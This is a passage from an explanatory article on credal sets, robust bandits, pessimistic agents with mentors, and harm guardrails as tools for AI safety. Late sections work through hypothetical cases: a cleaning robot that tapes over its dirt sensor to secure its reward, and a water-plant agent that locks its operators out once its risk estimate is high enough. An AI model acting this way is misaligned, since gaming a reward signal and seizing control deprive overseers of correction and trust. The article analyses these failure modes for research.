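| Credal set, Hurwicz's rule with α = 0.25 | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| Credal set, minimax regret | 856 | 119 | 25 |
| Credal set, Hurwicz's rule with α = 0.75 | 850 | 112 | 38 |
| Credal set, maximin | 830 | 93 | 77 |

The maximin player abstains whenever δ falls between its lowest and highest probability of heads. The gap between those two probabilities is 98/(n + 100), which shrinks from 94 percentage points at the first bet to 2 at the last. As a result, nearly half of the player's 77 abstentions come in the first hundred games.

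The wide set is a serious handicap only in the early games. A player who knew the bias would earn an average of 0.41 units per game, or 8.2 units over the first twenty. By abstaining, the maximin player misses about 3.9 of those 8.2 units, but only about 8 of 410 over the whole test.

Caution didn't protect the credal players from losing money either. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis report that the flat-prior player was also the best at avoiding net losses. Some lost bets are inevitable in this game, and players who had abstained early had fewer winnings to cover them. The player worst at avoiding net losses chose at random among the options its rule permitted, which in this game are the same options that maximality permits. In the 77 or so games where the maximin player abstained, the random chooser had a one-in-three chance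 of betting on heads and the same chance of betting on tails.

Radzvilas and colleagues conclude that designers face an "ambiguity dilemma": a wider set represents ignorance better but leads to worse decisions. None of the nine decision rules they tried avoided it. Dempster–Shafer theory, which also represents uncertainty with upper and lower limits, narrowed the range slightly faster but did not increase earnings.

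However, the results depend heavily on how the researchers built the set. Each model's prior carries as much weight as a hundred earlier tosses. After h heads in n tosses, the player that uses Hurwicz's rule with α = 0.25 always bets according to the midpoint of its range, (h + 50)/(n + 100). A Bayesian with a single prior equivalent to having seen fifty heads in a hundred tosses would make the same bets and lag behind the flat prior by the same amount.

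A set can also start just as wide and learn much faster. Suppose its forecasts run from (h + 0.02)/(n + 2) to (h + 1.98)/(n + 2). The range still starts at 0.01 to 0.99, but after four tosses it is only 33 percentage points wide, and a maximin player would abstain in about three games out of a thousand. So the slow learning in this task came from the weight each model gave to its starting opinion.

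The task also suits a flat prior because the tosses are independent with a fixed bias, as the Bayesian assumes. Radzvilas and colleagues acknowledge that other single priors would do worse, and that problems where the players are unsure of the structure might favour sets.

### Dropping models that predicted badly

Ordinary updating drops a model only if it gave the evidence a probability of exactly zero. A model that gave it one chance in a billion stays in the set. Cattaneo, in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, treats such sudden jumps as a weakness of the usual rules. The alternative, called the alpha-cut, finds the model that gave the evidence the highest probability and drops every model that gave it less than α times as much. (This α is unrelated to the one in Hurwicz's rule.)

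This removes the inertia in the two-headed coin example. With α at 0.75, ten heads in a row eliminate every model whose prior probability that the coin is two-headed was below about 0.75. After updating, the remaining models all give that hypothesis a probability above 0.999.

Peden and colleagues tested the alpha-cut in the same betting task, with α at 0.75, and found no significant improvement in profits. Their cut keeps the lowest probability of heads at or above three-quarters of the highest, and does the same separately for tails. It therefore raises the value of both bets by similar amounts and seldom changes which one looks better. For example, after eight heads in nine tosses, with δ at 0.7, the flat-prior player bets on heads, which is the right bet if the coin's bias is 0.9. The player that uses Hurwicz's rule with α = 0.25 bets on tails, with or without the alpha-cut.

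Treating heads and tails separately also produces probabilities that contradict each other. After three heads and one tail, the player gives heads a probability of at least 0.736 and tails at least 0.721. If both tickets cost 0.6, even a maximin player would buy both, paying 1.2 for a certain prize of 1.

The same version can create a new kind of inertia. If the agent starts out completely ignorant and the coin always lands heads, the range becomes 0.75 to 1 after the first toss and never narrows again. This seems to happen because the agent tests the models on one toss at a time. If it tested them on the whole record, a model with a fixed probability of heads would stay in the set after 200 heads only if that probability were at least 0.9986. Using the same set of remaining models for all bets would also remove the contradiction between heads and tails.

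That wouldn't make the alpha-cut safe. With α at 0.75, a single head eliminates the hypothesis that the coin is fair, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one toss. Peden and colleagues add that, under any of the leading decision rules, an agent that uses the alpha-cut must keep track of its past choices or risk accepting a series of bets that is certain to lose.

### Learning which set is true

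Researchers in learning theory start the agent with many hypotheses instead of one wide set that has to shrink. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every action, and the agent tries to get as much reward as the true hypothesis guarantees.

The simplest version is the robust bandit. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe it as a game between a learner and nature. Nature first picks a true hypothesis h\*, which the learner doesn't see. In each round:

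1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. Nature picks any distribution from the credal set h\*(x).
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives a known reward r(x, y).

Nature can pick a different distribution every time and can react to everything the learner has done. The worst-case value of an arm under a hypothesis h is

v<sub>h</sub>(x) = min<sub>P∈h(x)</sub> E<sub>y∼P</sub>[r(x, y)].

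Let V\* be the highest worst-case value of any arm under the true hypothesis. The learner's regret after T rounds is

R<sub>T</sub> = T V\* − E[Σ<sub>t</sub> r(x<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>)].

The benchmark is the reward a maximin agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not what nature would do.

This benchmark is weaker than the usual one, which is the best single arm in hindsight. Suppose that under the true hypothesis, the left arm pays 1 on between 40 and 80 per cent of pulls and the right arm on between 50 and 60 per cent. The worst-case values are 0.4 and 0.5, so V\* is 0.5. Suppose also that the left arm actually pays on 80 per cent of pulls and the right arm on 55 per cent. A learner that pulls the right arm 1,000 times earns about 550, which is 50 more than the benchmark of 500, so its regret is −50. Pulling the left arm every time would have earned about 800, so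 the learner's regret against the usual benchmark is 250.

Learners can reach the weaker benchmark in many problems where they cannot reach the stronger one. Agnostic learning makes no assumptions about the environment and competes with the best policy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak note that for finite classes its regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, so a class of a million policies multiplies regret by a thousand. For infinite classes, agnostic learning is often impossible. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of robust MDPs in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

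A learner can also do better than one pessimistic hypothesis guarantees, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If the left arm pays out with a constant probability of 80 per cent, then "between 40 and 80 per cent" and "exactly 80 per cent" are both true. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis in its class must roughly match the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers. If the class includes "exactly 80 per cent", the learner's average reward must be close to 0.8.

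### From one class of bandits to robust MDPs

Kosoy introduced these problems in 2024 under the name "imprecise bandits" and proved that, for a large class of them with a linear structure, a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to the order of √T. The average shortfall per round then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a learner that plays a hundred times as long can expect its average shortfall to fall to about a tenth.

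Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of problems. An "arm" can be a complete policy for an episode of many steps, and an "outcome" can be everything that happens during that episode, so the framework covers robust MDPs that the agent must learn by acting in them. Most earlier work on robust MDPs assumed that the agent trains in a simulator within a known distance of the real environment.

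The method keeps a running estimate of how the environment behaves. In each round, the agent picks an action at random, with probabilities chosen so that, on average, it either earns nearly what the hypotheses not clearly ruled out by the estimate guarantee or gains information that helps tell them apart. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how well any such choice of probabilities can do, and so how hard the class of hypotheses is to learn.

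With sets, similarity works in only one direction. If an arm seems to pay 60 per cent of the time, the hypothesis "between 40 and 80 per cent" fits perfectly, because it allows the rate to be 60 per cent every time. But if the estimate is "between 40 and 80 per cent", the hypothesis "exactly 60 per cent" doesn't fit. The coefficient therefore measures how far the estimate extends outside the hypothesis, not how far the hypothesis extends beyond the estimate.

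For a robust MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret after T episodes is at most of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T<sup>2/3</sup>. Cutting the bound on average regret per episode to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes under the new bound and a thousand times as many under the old one. For linear bandits, they also improve the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear. However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any efficient algorithm could achieve √T regret in robust MDPs.

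### An ellipsoid that grows with experience

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for a narrower class of robust bandits. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball, which is an interval in one dimension and a disc in two. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcome. Nature can choose any distribution whose average satisfies the equations.

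Suppose the arm is a dial setting x between −1 and 1, and the outcome is a pair of readings, output y<sub>1</sub> and purity y<sub>2</sub>. The reward is their sum. The true equation is y<sub>1</sub> = x/2. No equation constrains purity, so it can vary arbitrarily within the permitted range. The learner knows that some linear equation holds but not which one.

The learner writes each combination of arm and average outcome as a list of numbers, (1, x, y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>). The combinations that satisfy the true equation lie in a flat slice through the origin of this four-dimensional space. If there were no noise, the learner could map the slice directly, adding one new direction whenever it saw something new. Since there is noise, it keeps an ellipsoid instead, which contains the combinations it currently treats as possible. Their simpler algorithm works in blocks of n rounds:

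1. Start with a tiny ellipsoid around the origin, too small to contain any real combination.
2. If some arm has no possible outcome inside the ellipsoid, choose that arm. Otherwise, work out each arm's worst reward over the outcomes inside the ellipsoid, and choose the arm with the best worst case.
3. Play the chosen arm n times and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it. If not, leave the ellipsoid alone.

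This reverses the approach that led to inertia. The learner starts by treating almost nothing as possible and adds possibilities only when it sees them. If purity has been 0.5 in every block so far, it plans as though purity will stay at 0.5. If nature then lowers purity, the learner earns less than it expected during that block and stretches the ellipsoid to allow for low purity from then on. If purity never drops, the learner never has to learn about low purity.

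The proof splits the blocks by whether the average falls inside the ellipsoid. If it does, the learner has earned at least the worst case it planned for, which is at most slightly below V\* because the ellipsoid stays close to the true slice. The error comes only from noise in the averages and is of order 1/√n per round. If the average falls outside, the learner may have lost a lot in every round of the block. But the learner then stretches the ellipsoid, increasing its volume by at least 40 per cent. The volume can't grow without limit, so this happens only order log n times. Adding the two kinds of loss gives about n log n + T/√n, and setting n to T<sup>2/3</sup> gives regret of order T<sup>2/3</sup>, up to logarithmic factors.

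The bound describes how regret grows but gives little information about short runs. A million rounds make 100 blocks of 10,000, and for the dial the proof allows up to 123 stretches, so it doesn't rule out a heavy loss in every block. The bound also grows with the gap between the best and worst possible rewards, which would be 1,001 on the gambling machine with the trap.

The better algorithm doesn't wait for a block to finish. It replaces the ellipsoid's hard edge with a penalty and picks the arm that maximises

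min<sub>y</sub> [r(x, y) + λ p(x, y)],

where p measures the squared distance from the centre of the ellipsoid and equals 1 at its edge. The learner plays that arm until n times the value of p for the average outcome reaches 1, where n is now the number of rounds played so far in the block. A glaring surprise therefore ends the block after a few rounds, while a slight one takes much longer. Each block adds about λ to the regret, each round adds about 1/λ, and there are only about log T blocks. Setting λ to √T gives regret of order √T, again up to logarithmic factors. No learner can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require regret of that order. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, found the improvement from T<sup>2/3</sup> to √T.

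### Where efficient learning stops

The hardest calculation is choosing the arm, because each arm's value is a minimum over outcomes and the learner has to find the arm where that minimum is largest. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation. For the simpler algorithm, this maximisation has nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. A method Daniel Bienstock published in 2016 solves such problems to high accuracy in polynomial time.

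Small changes to the problem make it much harder.

| Change | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball | NP-hard |
| The arms form a simplex | Still efficient, because only its corners matter |
| The arms form a general polytope | NP-hard |
| The equations can multiply the arm by the outcome | NP-hard |

A simplex is a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions. The possible proportions of several outcomes form a simplex because they must add up to 1, so the result in the top row affects many natural problems. In each NP-hard case, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still computationally hard.

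### What still has to be true

These guarantees replace the usual realizability assumption with a weaker one, that the agent's class contains at least one true partial description of the environment rather than a full one. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but people's behaviour is harder to predict and may depend on what the robot did to them earlier. A hypothesis can give fixed probabilities for the objects and a wide set of probability distributions for the people's behaviour, and it remains true whatever the people do within that set.

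If the robot's gripper wears out and starts to slip more often than any hypothesis allows, every hypothesis in the class is false and the guarantee no longer applies. A designer could make this less likely by adding looser hypotheses, but these guarantee less. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but its worst case is the worst the environment could do, so it guarantees the agent nothing useful.

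In a robust bandit, a hypothesis also has to hold in every round, so it can't describe a pattern that unfolds over time. A coin that alternates between tails and heads lands heads with probability 0 in one round and 1 in the next. A credal set that contains both must also contain every mixture of them, so it allows any probability of heads and expresses complete ignorance. The framework for robust MDPs can describe a pattern over time if it fits within an episode. It can't describe the coin whose runs keep doubling in length, because those runs eventually outlast any episode of fixed length.

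## Does worst-case planning make an agent safer?

Aryal and colleagues used the gambling machine with the hidden trap to compare worst-case planning with planning from a single prior. At the start of each run, a program decided which arm paid better and whether the world was risky, meaning that the better-paying arm carried the trap. The set-based agent had probabilities for which arm paid better but none for whether the world was risky, so it planned for the worse of the two possibilities. The Bayesian agents started with a definite probability that the world was risky.

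Regret here is the expected shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true world. Each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret, whether or not the trap springs, and each needless pull of the poor arm adds 0.4. The results imply that a run lasted 100 pulls.

| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Set-based | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
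| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% risky | Set-based | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In the mostly risky worlds, the set-based agent did exactly as well as the Bayesian with the right prior. In the median run, each pulled the trapped arm once while learning which arm was which. The Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it about 64 times. It seems to have learned about the trap only by setting it off, since a trap with a 1 per cent chance of springing on each pull has a 63 per cent chance of springing at least once in 100 pulls. The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action that looked best. Versions that explored more, by acting on a world drawn at random from their current beliefs, did little better with the wrong prior, with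 a catastrophe rate of 64.5 per cent.

In the mostly safe worlds, the set-based agent pulled the poor arm 99 times out of 100 in the median run. The poor arm never carries the trap, so pulling it gave the agent no evidence about whether the other arm did. The agent's regret would therefore grow by 0.4 per pull for as long as it played.

### What the trap experiment favoured

The agent's set of models included the true one, with the exact payout rates and the size of the loss. The Bayesian agent that failed also had the truth among its hypotheses, but it assigned a probability of 1 per cent to a danger that was present in 99 per cent of worlds. Aryal and colleagues call this prior misspecified, but every agent's hypotheses included the truth, a condition known as realizability. The experiment therefore tested a badly weighted prior, but it did not test what happens when none of an agent's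 models describes the world.

The prior also had to understate the probability of the risky world, putting it below the roughly 4 per cent at which a Bayesian switches to the poor arm. A Bayesian that started with even odds would have been about as cautious as the set-based agent and would have had the same large regret in safe worlds.

Whether caution lowers average regret depends on how common risky worlds are. A Bayesian that pulls the rich arm until the trap springs has an average regret of about 609 in a risky world, while the set-based agent has a regret of about 40 in a safe one. So the Bayesian does better on average if fewer than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky. A designer who knew the actual share of risky worlds could use it as the prior, so the set is most useful when that share is unknown.

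### Two tests without learning

In a second experiment, the interval bandit, one arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities before every pull. The set-based agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. Its regret per pull is highest, at 0.3, when the first arm's probability is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4. A Bayesian agent that was sure of those two probabilities would always pull the first arm, and its regret would be 0.5 per pull if the true probabilities were 0.3 and 0.8.

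Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues concede that an agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pick the second arm. The test therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, but not that a sensible prior would do badly. The set-based agent also keeps pulling the second arm no matter how often the first gives more reward. That is the right choice if the rewards are designed to lure it away, but it loses reward if the first arm is simply better.

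The researchers also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box according to what it expects the agent to do. The agent can take only the opaque box, or take it along with a second box worth 1. The opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking one box is worth 10a on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10a, so taking one box is better when a is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every accuracy tested. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so its success came from evaluating whole policies, not from planning for the worst case.

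### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that builds its set of models from a prior. The agent has a countable list of world-models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It adds models to the set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across the set. If β is 0.95, the agent ignores only the least probable models, whose combined probability is less than 5 per cent.

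An agent that plans for the worst case would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs. The mentor chooses the action if, under those two models, following the mentor would earn sufficiently more reward than the agent's own plan would in its worst case. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent has no plan with a worst-case reward above 0, the lowest possible reward.

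The guarantees assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both on the agent's lists, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall to 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and asks for help with a probability that shrinks to 0. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that the models are powerful enough to detect. With probability at least

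1 − (1 − β)/(c<sub>E</sub>w),

the agent never causes E for the first time. Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The number c<sub>E</sub> compares that model's prior probability with the prior probability of a doctored copy, which matches the true world until E happens and then pays nothing forever.

The copy and the original fit the evidence equally well until E happens, so their relative weights don't change before then. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the agent's set, and the copy assigns a value of 0 to everything after E for any plan that causes it. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor, even if nobody has told it that E is bad or described E to it.

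The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a thousand and the copy has a hundredth of the true model's weight, a 95 per cent guarantee requires a β of 0.9999995. If the agent first watches the mentor until the true model's probability reaches one half, 0.99975 is enough. The theorem also applies to welcome events, such as the first cure for a disease.

The agent can still improve on its mentor by familiar means. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for complex worlds, and their performance results don't establish how long the agent needs to catch up with the mentor.

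### Checking each action for possible harm

A designer can also let another system do the planning and use the set of models only to veto actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from an action under every plausible theory and blocks the action if the highest estimate exceeds a limit.

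A theory counts as plausible if its current probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all more probable ones. The guarantee assumes that the true theory has a positive prior probability, w. If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm stays at or below the highest estimate among the plausible theories at every step and for every action. This holds even if the observations depend on each other.

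An experiment tested the guardrail on a ten-armed bandit that explodes if a single reward is too high. The agent had 1,024 theories of the rewards, which it initially considered equally likely. A 95 per cent guarantee then needs an α below about 0.00005, and at that level every theory counts as plausible at the start. With α this small, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died but also earned little. With α close to 1, the agent often died. With intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

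In this test the average used the right prior, because it weighted the theories equally and the program drew the true theory with equal chances. Planning with the set had done better than planning with a very bad prior in the trap experiment, but here it had no clear advantage at the settings that let the agent do useful work.

Even if an agent limits the risk of each action, the total risk grows with the number of actions. If each action has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93 per cent.

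The set may be more useful when the evidence can never distinguish two theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well. An average could give the first theory too little weight to matter, but a guardrail with a small enough α is very likely to keep both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

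In a follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) return to a single distribution. They propose training a predictor to approximate one Bayesian posterior, without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two quantities. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, and the other is how much training could increase that share. They argue that both are small, but they haven't measured either in a working system.

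The proof covers predictors that would cause harm by understating risks in a coordinated way. It doesn't cover ordinary prediction errors or establish whether the ideal posterior would reflect the relevant dangers. The 2024 guardrail used the highest risk estimate among plausible theories because the average might be wrong about those dangers.

### Proofs that hold for every model in a set

A third proposal uses sets in formal proofs of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three parts. A world model describes what the AI's outputs could cause, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

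The world model can include a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier then has to check every behaviour in the set. An engineer can then describe a machine precisely without pretending to have a precise model of the people around it. *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of Dalrymple's earlier plan, recommends infra-Bayesianism for this kind of uncertainty.

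The guarantee assumes that the world model covers every relevant effect and that the specification captures what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for errors in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps. They reply to sceptics that any safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but the model may still be inaccurate.

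In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) turned the idea into a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep an AI system within proven limits for any starting conditions in a plausible range. One goal was a working deployment in a field such as electricity grid management. By May 2026, the plan had changed. In the programme's revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building tools for modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as its first application.

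### When the danger is somewhere else

All these guarantees depend on the set containing the truth, or at least a true description of what matters. If it doesn't, caution can backfire. Suppose we change the trap experiment by putting the trap on the poorer arm, which none of the agent's hypotheses allows. That arm is then worth 0.3 − 10 = −9.7 per pull. The set-based agent recognises it as the poorer arm, concludes that it must be safe, and keeps pulling it. The Bayesian that expected a safe world pulls the rich arm and earns 0.7 per pull.

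If the trap springs, the set-based agent concludes that this must be the higher-reward arm after all, because its models allow traps only there. It then switches to the other arm, which is the right choice for the wrong reason. The agent could not have switched if the trap had destroyed it.

A larger set would have helped, but someone would have had to think of including models with the trap on either arm. Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by letting the class of world-models include every probabilistic model that a program can approximate. That class is so large that assuming it contains the true model is hardly a restriction, but no practical program can plan with it.

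### A wrong goal

Worst-case planning over a set of world-models protects an agent's reward, but not what its designer meant the reward to measure. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward when its sensor detects no dirt. Cleaning earns 9.8 if dirt builds up at the usual rate and 6 if it builds up much faster. Taping over the sensor earns 9.5 either way. A Bayesian agent that gives the faster rate a 5 per cent probability expects 9.61 from cleaning, so it cleans. A maximin agent compares the worst cases, which are 6 for cleaning and 9.5 for taping, so it tapes over the sensor.

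In this example, worst-case planning makes the wrong goal more harmful, though it need not always do so. If nobody has ever covered the sensor and β is high enough, Cohen and Hutter's agent would include a model in which covering the sensor ends reward, so the agent would leave it alone. But once somebody has covered the sensor during a repair, Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer applies to that event.

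A designer can also treat the goal as uncertain. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a system to have several safety specifications, or a distribution over them, and the 2024 harm guardrail can include rival interpretations of "harm" among its theories. The agent would then avoid taping over the sensor if one interpretation counted that as harm. This works only if the designer includes a suitable interpretation, just as protection against a trap requires a model that contains the trap. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

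### When doing nothing also looks dangerous

A worst-case planner can take drastic action if its models imply that leaving things alone is dangerous, although people often expect it to be timid. Suppose an agent helps to run a water plant and counts an accident as a loss of 1,000. Its models allow any probability of an accident from 0 to w if it carries on as normal. It could ask the operators to add a safety check, which loses 5 and reduces the risk by two-fifths. Or it could lock the operators out and run the plant alone, which loses 40 but, according to its models, reduces the risk by nine-tenths.

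| w | Lower expectation of carrying on | Lower expectation of asking for a check | Lower expectation of locking operators out | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −10 | −11 | −41 | Carry on |
| 3% | −30 | −23 | −43 | Ask for a check |
| 10% | −100 | −65 | −50 | Lock operators out |

The agent seizes control once w passes 7 per cent. A Bayesian agent that put the probability of an accident at 1 per cent would carry on in all three cases. At 10 per cent it would also lock the operators out, so using a single prior doesn't rule out that behaviour. But a maximin agent acts on the highest probability in its range, even if most of its models give a much lower one.

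In the factory example, maximin discouraged repairing the valve because the agent knew less about the effects of a repair. At the water plant, the agent knows less about the operators. Maximin tends to favour whatever the agent can predict best, and an agent may predict its own actions better than people's actions.

The lockout looks attractive partly because the agent's models understate the risk of an accident afterwards. If they allowed a 5 per cent chance of an accident after a lockout, the lockout's lower expectation would fall to −90, and with w at 10 per cent the agent would ask for a check instead. A designer therefore has to be as pessimistic about the agent's competence as about everyone else's.

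Cohen and Hutter's results count against the worry that the agent would seize control, as long as their assumptions hold. They prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent expects no benefit from causing an event that has never happened before. If the agent has never locked the operators out, its set includes a model in which doing so ends all future reward. If its other options look equally hopeless, it lets the mentor decide. The protection is weaker if the operators once handed over control in an emergency, because a takeover then has a precedent. The protection also requires a mentor who can respond before an accident happens.

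A harm guardrail might allow the lockout. Suppose a predictor puts the probability of an accident at 10 per cent if the plant carries on and 1 per cent after a lockout. The 2026 rule compares an action with abstaining, so the lockout would pass if abstaining means carrying on and only an accident counts as harm. To block it, the designer would have to count the loss of human control as a harm too. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 0.5 per cent would block both options, but the plant would still be running, with a 10 per cent risk of an accident. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes the general point that a guardrail that stops every unsafe output may still create risk through what it excludes. It also proves that, for a language model that can produce any text, a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which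 outputs break the rules.

### Does any deployed agent plan this way?

There seems to be no public record of a deployed general-purpose AI agent that chooses its actions by the worst case over a credal set. The closest systems in use are much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention aircraft controllers, for which engineers can write an adequate model of the surroundings by hand, and robots and drones proven to stay within a safe region. Engineers prove properties of these controllers before anyone uses them, but the controllers don't plan with a credal set.

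*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* uses credal sets to predict how vehicles will move and to control an artificial pancreas. It reports better results than a standard ensemble of Bayesian neural networks, but these were research case studies. The method also needs more computation than a single network.

Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as the first proof of concept for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. It handles only problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state, so it couldn't run the workshop machine or a water plant. They list planning over several steps as future work. ARIA's programme is closer to practical use, but according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the latest £22 million funds eight projects on proofs about software and hardware. Ammann still lists models with imprecise probabilities among the things the programme hopes to make possible before it ends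 in late 2027.
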